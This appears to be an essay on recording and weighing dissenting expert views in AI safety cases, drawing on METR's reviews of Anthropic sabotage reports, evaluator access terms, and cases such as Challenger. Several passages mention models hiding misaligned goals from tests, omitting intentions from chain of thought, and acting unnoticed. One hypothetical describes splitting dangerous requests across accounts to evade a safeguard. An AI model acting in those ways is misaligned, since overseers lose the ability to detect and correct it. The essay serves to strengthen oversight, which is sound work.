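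The report's authors said that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought they could have settled some of the disagreements with more time, but published without waiting for a consensus. This seems right, because waiting would have kept both the report and the objections from readers. But they didn't say which concerns they did not endorse, so someone who finds an objection in METR's review can't tell whether the authors think it is mistaken or agree with it but haven't acted on it. A one-line reply to each objection would have made this clear.

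Reviewers can also change a report before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that an earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, so the published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

In one exchange, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model punished for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible, but it investigated further, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report. METR drew on this information for one of its remaining significant issues, that the model might pursue misaligned goals without writing about them.

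That is a good result for a review, but without METR's footnote a reader would see 12 issues and not know there had been 23.

### How METR rates claims and objections

METR rates each of a report's main claims on whether the report gives enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It also grades each of its objections as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but doesn't affect the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably affect the main conclusion.

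METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, rates 15 claims. METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims, but no critical issues.

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected models to recognize that the test scenarios were artificial. It also pointed to some low-severity misbehavior that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

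METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR responded to the section on automated research in much the same way.

A company could truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion without telling readers that METR thought the argument was weak. A safety case should report separately whether a reviewer accepts the conclusion and whether they accept the argument for it. The difference matters most before a release, when the company doesn't yet have weeks of uneventful public use of the model as evidence and has to rely on the argument that the reviewer found weak.

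METR's grades have a related limitation. They measure how much an issue affects the conclusion, so a report can argue very badly for a conclusion the reviewer believes for other reasons and still have no critical issues. METR could add a grade for whether the conclusion follows from the report alone.

### Who controls what outside reviewers publish

An outside reviewer's objection is useful to the public only if the reviewer can publish it. During the 2025 pilot, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. But METR largely agreed with Anthropic, so the pilot was not a serious test of that understanding.

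OpenAI had tighter control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) discloses in a note at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A company has good reason to check for trade secrets, but it is hard to see why its communications staff should approve a safety finding.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside reviewers of the company's risk reports to protect confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic has promised that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs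 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

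*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will tell the public what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

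However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Transluce found a problem in a comparable OpenAI model, the board's committee would hear about it but the public would not.

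Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Other reviewers should ask for them, because they let readers tell a reviewer who found nothing from one who couldn't publish what they found.

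Another of Apollo's terms could make it hard to report dissent by OpenAI's staff. Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This may work well for facts, such as whether OpenAI ran a particular test. But if an employee thinks a safety conclusion is too optimistic, Apollo can hardly establish that opinion from other records, so it could publish the opinion only if OpenAI attested that the employee held it.

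### What Anthropic's policy does with staff objections

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft each risk report and collect internal feedback on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then pass everything to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company that helps choose the board.

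Internal criticism therefore reaches people above the executives who made the decision, but the policy doesn't require anyone to answer it in writing or publish it. Anthropic published the internal review of its pilot report by choice.

Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose a recipient who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy includes a commitment to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, so many people could notice if the public version was misleading. However, an employee who thinks a risk rated "very low" is really "low" isn't reporting a breach, and the policy has no equivalent of the NRC's review panel, written decision and appeal for that kind of disagreement.

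Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. The Trust can also request a review, a power Anthropic (2026) gave it in April. Anthropic sends the report to the outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have approved the report, so a serious objection could come too late to affect their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review, and may later require this.

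### A model dissent entry

An entry for a disagreement can be short if it answers the questions a board would ask. The example below uses the invented company whose five experts disagreed about what stops attackers. The chance that the safeguards fail within a year is still 15%, and the limit for the total risk is 4% a year, as before. The safety case uses the figure from the majority (A, B and C), and this entry for the minority (D and E) appears next to it.

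| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Contested claim | Claim 3.2: if the safeguards fail, the chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's decisive help is about 4%. |
| Position and estimate | D and E put the chance at 40%. Both gave this figure before the group discussion and kept it afterward. |
| Basis | They think that most attackers fail at planning and troubleshooting. In the company's tests, the model correctly diagnosed 31 of 40 failed laboratory procedures. |
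| Evidence that would settle it | A trial in which 40 novices attempt a difficult procedure with the model's help. If 8 or fewer succeed, D and E will lower their estimate to 10%. If 20 or more succeed, A, B and C will raise theirs to 30%. |
| Response | A, B and C accept the test result but think that carrying out a repair is much harder than diagnosing the fault. D and E don't find this sufficient. |
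| Effect on the conclusion | The total risk is 0.6% a year if the claim is right and 6% if D and E are right. |
| Disposition | Open. The board is holding the release until the trial ends. The head of biosecurity is responsible for the trial and for updating this entry. |
| Date | Entered March 3. Next review when the trial ends or on June 1, whichever comes first. |

The experts have agreed in advance on what they would conclude from the trial, which makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result. If 8 or fewer novices succeed, D and E's estimate of the total risk falls to 1.5% (15% of 10%), and all five experts put the risk under the limit. If 20 or more succeed, the majority's estimate rises to 4.5%, and all five put the risk over the limit. Any result in between might leave the experts divided, and the board would then have to decide despite their disagreement.

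The board can't mark this entry as a residual doubt, because that would mean accepting a possible 6% risk when the limit is 4%. It could if better safeguards cut the chance of failure from 15% to 5%, because the total risk would then be 2% even on D and E's view.

A review as thorough as the one of DeepMind's safety case would raise far too many objections to give each an entry of this length. The authors could write a full entry for each objection that might change the conclusion, and one line for each of the others saying how it was handled.

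### Anonymity

The public version of the entry doesn't name D and E, but colleagues might recognize them from their reasons, especially on a panel of five. The company should let them check the wording before publication. If they still worry about their careers, someone outside their management chain, such as the chair of the outside review, could keep their names and pass questions to them.

Readers can't judge an anonymous expert's knowledge or conflicts of interest, or tell whether two anonymous objections come from the same person. An entry can reduce these problems by giving each expert's field and whether they work for the company or own shares in it. Some people will be willing to use their names, as Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger did for the internal review of Anthropic's pilot report.

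Barrett and colleagues recommend that the organization act as a safety case's author, within a culture that doesn't blame people for raising problems. This is sensible for the main argument, because the organization should take responsibility for it. But each objection still needs to be attributed to an individual, even an anonymous one, who can say whether the organization's answer is satisfactory.

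### Confidential evidence

Sometimes the answer to an objection is confidential. METR's 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report labels these objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR objected that Anthropic needed to investigate the cause, and dropped the objection after Anthropic explained it privately. Readers don't learn the explanation, but they know that METR raised the question and found the answer good enough.

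Private evidence can also reveal new problems. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could complete suspicious tasks without attracting attention, was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

When developers must withhold evidence, Barrett and colleagues recommend that they say it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. METR also considers whether any redaction matters to its disagreements with the report, which is a useful test for a dissent entry. Developers may have to hide a laboratory method or a detail of how they trained the model, but they can usually publish that the objection exists and how it affects the conclusion.

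Developers should be especially careful not to redact uncertainty. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so the company gave the public a definite answer to a question it had privately treated as close.

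### Updating after release

New evidence will arrive after a company publishes its safety case, and the record should show what people believed before that evidence arrived. METR has published two versions of each of its early 2026 reviews, one for Anthropic's original text and one for the expected revision. METR advises readers to use the original review of the report on automated research. METR (2026) promised to update its review of the sabotage report again if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

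Axios reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In March, METR had warned that Anthropic's tests might be missing misbehavior by Opus 4.6. The incidents are a good reason to revisit METR's objection, though they don't show that it was right about that model. If Anthropic had kept a dissent entry that called for a new review after any serious incident, someone would already have been responsible for that review.

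Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months. Each report should repeat the open objections from the last one, with a dated note of what has changed. If the company withdraws the disputed claim or stops using the model, it can mark the objection as closed, but it should keep the original text. A later reviewer can then see who raised the problem, when, and what the company did about it.

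## Weighing minority views as a reviewer

When a safety case contains a dissent entry, a reviewer has to decide whether the objection should stop the release. METR's severity grades indicate how much an objection would affect a report's conclusion, but the reviewer must also judge how likely the objector is to be right and what probability is high enough to matter. By then the evaluators should have removed any view that can't survive technical challenge, as the NRC requires in hazard studies, so the remaining views should be defensible.

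The reviewer can take the questions in this order:

1. Would the decision change if the minority were right?
2. Does the minority point to a mechanism or to evidence?
3. Did anyone answer the objection, or did the others only outvote it?
4. How independent are the majority's views, and who gains from each answer?
5. Can a test settle the question before the decision?
6. Should the reviewer accept the safety case, impose conditions, ask for a test, delay or reject it?

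The same questions apply to a minority who think everyone else is too worried.

### The break-even weight

In the five-expert example, four estimates average 0.045%, the fifth is 5%, and the limit is 0.2%. The break-even weight is the smallest weight on a minority view at which the decision would change. If w is the weight on the fifth expert and the other four share the rest equally, the linear pool, in percent, is

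P = 5w + 0.045(1 − w)

Setting P to 0.2 and solving for w gives

w = (0.2 − 0.045) / (5 − 0.045) ≈ 3.1%

So to accept the safety case, the reviewer must think the chance that the fifth expert's figure is right is less than about 1 in 32, which means being very confident that a qualified colleague is wrong. Weighting the five experts equally would give the fifth 20%, more than six times the break-even weight.

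The result depends on the dissenter's estimate, which may be rough. If the fifth expert had said 2.5%, the break-even weight would be 6.3%. If they had said 0.15%, no weight could take the pool over the limit, and the reviewer could record the disagreement and move on. The result also depends on the formula, since with the logarithmic pool the fifth expert would need about 36% of the weight to change the decision. The linear pool is more useful here because its weights can represent the probability that each expert is right.

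An optimistic minority has much less influence on the pooled estimate than a pessimistic one. Suppose four experts put the risk at 5% and one puts it at 0.045%. The pooled estimate falls to 0.2% only if the optimist gets about 97% of the weight. This happens because, when the limit is low, even a small chance that the high figure is right puts the expected risk over it, not because of prejudice against optimists. A lone optimist can therefore hardly ever bring the estimate down enough through weighting alone, and has to change the others' minds or propose a test that would. The reviewer should make sure optimists get the chance to do so, particularly on an outside panel where most members already think the risk is high.

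### Reasons and answers

Suppose the fifth expert explains the 5% by saying that the safeguard screens each request separately, so an attacker could split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. A reviewer can check every part of that explanation. If the expert says only that 5% feels right for a model this capable, the reviewer has much less to check. But a specialist's unease may come from something they have noticed and can't yet put into words, so before giving up, the reviewer should ask the expert how they would get past the safeguard.

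Experts in the majority also need to give reasons for their view. The absence of past incidents is weak evidence about a model that nobody has released yet. An expert who gives a very low estimate of risk should be able to name what would stop an attacker.

The reviewer then looks for a reply to each of the dissenter's reasons. A good test is whether the reply would still answer the reason if nobody knew how many experts supported it. "The safeguard also compares requests across accounts, and it caught 46 of 50 split projects in testing" passes this test, but "Four of the five experts consider this unlikely" fails because it only reports how many experts agree. The dissenter need not be satisfied with the reply, but the reviewer should read the dissenter's response to it.

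### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. The forecast was around freezing, and the engineers thought the cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly at ignition. On the coldest previous launch, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), more hot gas had leaked past the seals than on any other launch. The engineers wanted to wait until the joints were at least that warm.

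NASA's booster managers objected strongly. They pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw it was having no effect. One manager told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and four managers decided, without the engineers, to recommend launching. The NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute. A booster joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

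The engineers' objection does well on the first three questions. The decision would have changed if they were right, and they had both a mechanism and evidence. NASA's point about the 75°F launch was a legitimate but weak answer. A presidential commission later looked at all the flights, including those without damage, and found seal damage on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is less than 1 in 200. The figures existed that night, but nobody had laid them out this way. A reviewer can help a dissenter a good deal by asking for the cases in which nothing went wrong.

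It is also odd to call the engineers a minority. Advising against the launch had been Thiokol's official position, and they became a minority only because the managers voted without them. Several people at Thiokol later said they had felt pressed to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. A reviewer who reads that "the panel" rejected an objection should find out who was allowed to vote and which side had to prove its case.

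### Why famous dissenters are a misleading sample

People tell the story of Challenger because the engineers were right and a disaster followed. When managers overrule an objection and nothing happens, hardly anyone writes about it. This can make dissenters seem right more often than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 1,000 serious dissents were right, and that people remember 20 of those 30 and 10 of the 970 that were wrong. Two-thirds of the remembered dissents would be right, compared with 3% of all dissents.

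Correct dissents can also be undercounted. If managers listen to a dissenter and fix the problem, there is no disaster, and nobody can be sure the dissenter was right. A year without a disaster is also only weak evidence against someone who put the yearly risk at 5%. So nobody knows what share of dissents are correct. An AI company could start to find out by recording a risk estimate with every dissent and reviewing each one after a year or two.

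A dissenter's view can matter even if it is probably wrong. With a success rate of only 3%, the fifth expert would have almost exactly the break-even weight.

Needless precautions are even less memorable. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country in case of a pandemic. Russell Alexander, one of its outside advisers, asked whether to stockpile the vaccine until the virus spread. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, then stopped in December after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. Alexander had asked a good question, but a reviewer who had studied only cases like Challenger might not have taken it seriously.

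### Independence and interests

Agreement among four experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that a handful of people who arrive at a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who picked it up from one another or from a common source.

The weight a lone dissent deserves depends on whether the experts in the majority formed their views independently. Suppose four experts agree and a fifth dissents, one side is right, the reviewer has no initial reason to favor either, and each expert working alone picks the right side 70% of the time. If all five worked alone, the odds favor the majority by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which leaves a 7% chance that the dissenter is right. If three of the four adopted the first one's opinion, the split is effectively one expert against one,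 and the chance is 50%. First-round answers can help a reviewer tell these cases apart, and so can asking each expert which sources they relied on. Dissenters can copy each other too, so two objections from the same research group may be worth little more than one.

Next, the reviewer should ask who gains from each answer, and then check whether that interest affected the work itself. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) discusses research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found a link to health problems, while none of those funded by industry did. The funding alone was grounds for suspicion, but the better reason for discounting some of the industry studies was that they had used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles.

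An AI company could make a similar mistake by testing a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards on. The model would refuse most of the tasks, and someone could take its refusals for inability. A reviewer who knows that the company wants a low estimate should look for choices like that.

Dissenters also have interests. A critic may work for a competitor or have built a career on warning about AI. An employee who objects to their own company's release usually has something to lose, which is good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right.

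### Dissent that delays or confuses

Some people object in order to prevent a decision. Biddle and Leuschner think climate science has suffered badly from this. In 2003 and 2005 two critics published papers attacking a well-known graph of the Northern Hemisphere's temperature. Climate scientists soon found that the first paper had used an incorrect version of the data and that the second had discarded a real warming pattern as noise. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired a US congressional committee, nevertheless used the dispute to demand funding records, computer code and a detailed research history from Michael Mann, one of the graph's authors. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost a lot of research time.

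Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

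The conditions fit an optimistic dissenter in an AI review quite well. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model can help with a biological attack, and a consultant hired by the developer disputes this with a test that no competent evaluator would accept. A false alarm would mostly harm the developer, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger.

An alarmed dissenter can't meet the third condition, however badly they argue. If a rival company paid for an exaggerated study of the same model, the criteria would not classify it as inappropriate dissent. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann make a similar objection, described in Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who claim that childhood vaccines are unsafe, do serious harm, but their claims go against drug companies' financial interests.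 Miller points out that these cases don't refute Biddle and Leuschner's account, because it offers sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. However, the cases do make the account less useful.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object to the second condition, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, as when one side sees a signal in the data and the other sees noise. They argue that any test for bad dissent will also exclude some useful dissent. A rule against financial interests, for example, would silence people on both sides. In a review of their book *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman mentions that a prominent defender of vaccine safety has investments in the vaccine industry, and that a former chair of the IPCC had investments in alternative energy. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann call targeting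 dissent "both misguided and dangerous".

Others have tried to repair the criteria. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, would keep all four conditions but judge them together and by degree, so that dissent could be harmful without meeting every one. Miller replaces them with three grounds, each sufficient to condemn a dissent: it came from an illegitimate political process, it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or it uses an unworkable standard of evidence. One of Miller's examples of the last is an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybugs. Almost all the ladybugs died after eight days. The researcher then repeated the experiment, stopped recording after seven days, and concluded that the corn was safe.

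De Melo-Martín and Intemann seem right that nobody, including a reviewer, should screen objections based on who made them or why. A company that could label its critics harmful would be tempted to do so often. De Melo-Martín and Intemann propose building trust in scientists instead, so that bad dissent does less damage. Building trust works less well for a company that makes money from the release it is assessing.

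But Biddle and Leuschner are right that answering the same bad argument repeatedly wastes effort, and a reviewer can limit that waste without silencing anyone. Each objection gets one written answer, and the reviewer reopens it only if the objector brings new evidence or shows that the answer missed the point. The objector should say what evidence would satisfy them and tie any request for documents to a particular claim. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* suggests that harmful dissent needs both skewed science and effective publicity. A closed review has no publicity, so a bad objection there mostly wastes time. It could do more damage after publication if the company's marketing staff quoted the optimist, or a campaign group quoted the alarmist, without the answer.

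### How far to follow the majority

The reviewer now has to use all this to decide how much weight to give each view, and may disagree with most of the experts about what the evidence shows. Philosophers have argued for years about a simpler version of this problem, in which two equally capable people study the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks that when two equally reliable people disagree, each should usually move a good way toward the other's view. Suppose two friends calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Over many dinners, they have been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither has a good reason to favor their own answer, so each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

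Christensen's other example is closer to a safety review. Two doctors examine a seriously ill patient and read the same literature. One gives theory A a 65% chance of explaining the symptoms and the other gives it 35%. The treatment for theory A is extremely painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the colleague's view is just as well supported and then order the painful treatment anyway. The first doctor should either conclude that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or become less confident.

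Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends giving equal weight to people one regards as equally reliable. In one example, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one friend is 70% confident of being right every time they disagree, that friend will eventually conclude that they are the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements. Elga thinks this is absurd. He argues that people should decide how likely they are to be right from what they knew before thinking the question through and from the circumstances of the disagreement, such as whether one of them was tired.

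This still leaves room to discount an answer that looks ridiculous. If one friend calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably think the second has made a mistake, because answers that look that wrong usually are. But if the second friend finds $28 just as ridiculous, and each has been right equally often in past disputes of this kind, the two answers should get equal weight again. A reviewer who finds 5% absurd should therefore ask whether the fifth expert finds 0.01% just as absurd.

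Kelly objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant once both people have stated their opinions. They are supposed to split the difference, even if one reasoned well and the other badly. Kelly thinks reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it. Suppose a mathematician proves a famous conjecture, and several colleagues independently and wrongly say the proof is unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because anyone can make a mistake without noticing. But a real proof is very strong evidence, and it should count for more than one colleague's failure to follow it. As more colleagues independently reject the proof, their combined opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh it.

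A reviewer who follows Elga would set the weights from the experts' qualifications and track records before reading their arguments. With five equally qualified experts, the fifth gets a weight of 20%, and the safety case fails. A reviewer who follows Kelly would also read the arguments, and could give the fifth expert well over or under 20%. Kelly's view seems to fit a reviewer's job better, since a company that only wanted to count opinions wouldn't need a reviewer. But the reviewer may trust their own reading too much, and Elga's argument about the horse races is a good reason to guard against that.

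A practical compromise is for the reviewer to write down a starting weight before reading the arguments, and move away from it only for reasons they can state. The starting weight also lets them work out how strong those reasons must be. Moving from a weight of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to the break-even weight of 3.1% (odds of about 1 to 31) requires evidence about eight times as likely to turn up if the fifth expert is wrong as if they are right. The fact that the reviewer found the argument unconvincing will rarely be evidence that strong.

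Neither view helps much when the experts disagree about nearly everything related to the question. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. To judge how reliable Beth is about abortion, Ann has to rely on her own views about souls, rights and other moral questions, and the two disagree about those as well. Elga concludes that Ann needn't treat Beth as an equal on the subject.

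The skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment were in a similar position. A company could use Elga's reasoning to dismiss all its critics, and the critics could dismiss the company with equal justification. A reviewer can partly avoid this by comparing both sides on narrower questions with known answers, such as how well last year's safeguards worked.

### Testing before the decision

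The factor of eight is also a useful standard for a test. Suppose the company hires a team to spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguard by splitting up requests, as the fifth expert suggested. The team has a 90% chance of succeeding if the expert is right about the safeguard and a 10% chance if the expert is wrong. The reviewer starts with a 20% probability that the fifth expert is right.

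If the team fails, the weight falls to 2.7% and the pooled risk to 0.18%, just under the limit. If the team succeeds, the weight rises to 69% and the pooled risk to about 3.5%. The reviewer can make a decision on either result, but a weaker test might not allow that. If the chances of success were 75% and 25%, a failure would leave the weight at 7.7% and the pooled risk at about 0.4%, still twice the limit. The result would be reassuring, but after two weeks of testing the company still couldn't justify a release.

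The fifth expert should agree to the probabilities before the test begins. If they think a team of outsiders has only a 30% chance of finding the weakness in two weeks, the company needs a better team or more time.

### The costs of both mistakes

How confident a reviewer must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In an example Biddle and Leuschner borrow from the philosopher Richard Rudner, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. More evidence reduces the uncertainty but, as *Inductive Risk* explains, can't show that the remaining uncertainty is low enough.

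Suppose a serious attack would cost $100 billion, including some value for the lives lost, and delaying the release for three months to run a thorough test would cost the company and its customers $300 million. Suppose also that the test would reliably show who is right, and that the company could remove the risk cheaply if the fifth expert is right.

Releasing the model now has an expected first-year loss of $5 billion (5% of $100 billion) if the fifth expert is right, and $45 million if the others are right. The delay costs $300 million in either case, and if the others are right, it does not reduce the $45 million expected loss.

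| Weight on the fifth expert | Expected loss from releasing now | Expected loss from delaying and testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $144 million | $344 million |
| 6% | $342 million | $342 million |
| 20% | $1,036 million | $336 million |

Delay is the better choice if the weight is above 6%, which is the $300 million cost of delay divided by the $5 billion loss it might avoid. If the test would catch the problem only 60% of the time, delay avoids less, and the threshold rises to 10%.

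This is higher than the 3.1% at which the safety case exceeds its limit. If the reviewer's weight is 5%, the calculation favors releasing a model that the limit forbids. The limit should take precedence, because the company chose it before anyone knew which answer would be convenient. If the board decides that the limit is too strict, it can change the limit for later models and explain why.

The $300 million deserves as much scrutiny as the 5%, and an optimistic minority's best argument may be that $300 million is too low. If the model would speed up the search for new medicines, a three-month delay could lead to deaths, and the right figure might be $3 billion. Delay would then be worthwhile only if the weight on the fifth expert were above 60%. The limit would still forbid the release, but the board would know how much the delay was costing.

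Delay is also more valuable if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because the losses from a mistake may then continue for years. Companies sometimes argue that a delay achieves nothing because a competitor will release something equally dangerous. The reviewer should ask for evidence of this, because it may be true, but any company can say it about its competitors.

### Choosing a disposition

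The reviewer has five main options for the safety case.

| Disposition | When it fits | What the reviewer has to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The dissent wouldn't change the decision, or its weight is clearly below break-even | Why the weight is so low |
| Impose conditions | A restriction would bring the risk under the limit even on the dissenter's view | Why the restriction would work if the dissenter is right |
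| Require a test | The weight is above break-even, and a test could bring it below | Which result would lead to which decision |
| Delay | Nobody can run a good enough test yet, but better evidence is coming | What the evidence is, when it is due, and who is responsible for getting it |
| Reject | The weight is above break-even, and nothing in prospect would bring it down | What the company would have to change before trying again |

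Setting conditions is often the easiest option because the experts don't have to agree. If the company at first released the model only to a few vetted laboratories, the fifth expert might lower their estimate from 5% to 0.15%. All five estimates would then be under the limit, so their average would be too, however they were weighted.

If the company wants a general release, the reviewer in the five-expert example should require the two-week test. The finding might read: "The fifth expert's starting weight is 20%, and the break-even weight is 3.1%. The expert describes a specific way past the safeguard, and the company has not answered it. I recommend accepting the case, with the dissent attached, if the team fails to get past the safeguard in two weeks. If the team succeeds, I recommend rejecting the case until the company has repaired the safeguard and a new team has tried to get past it."
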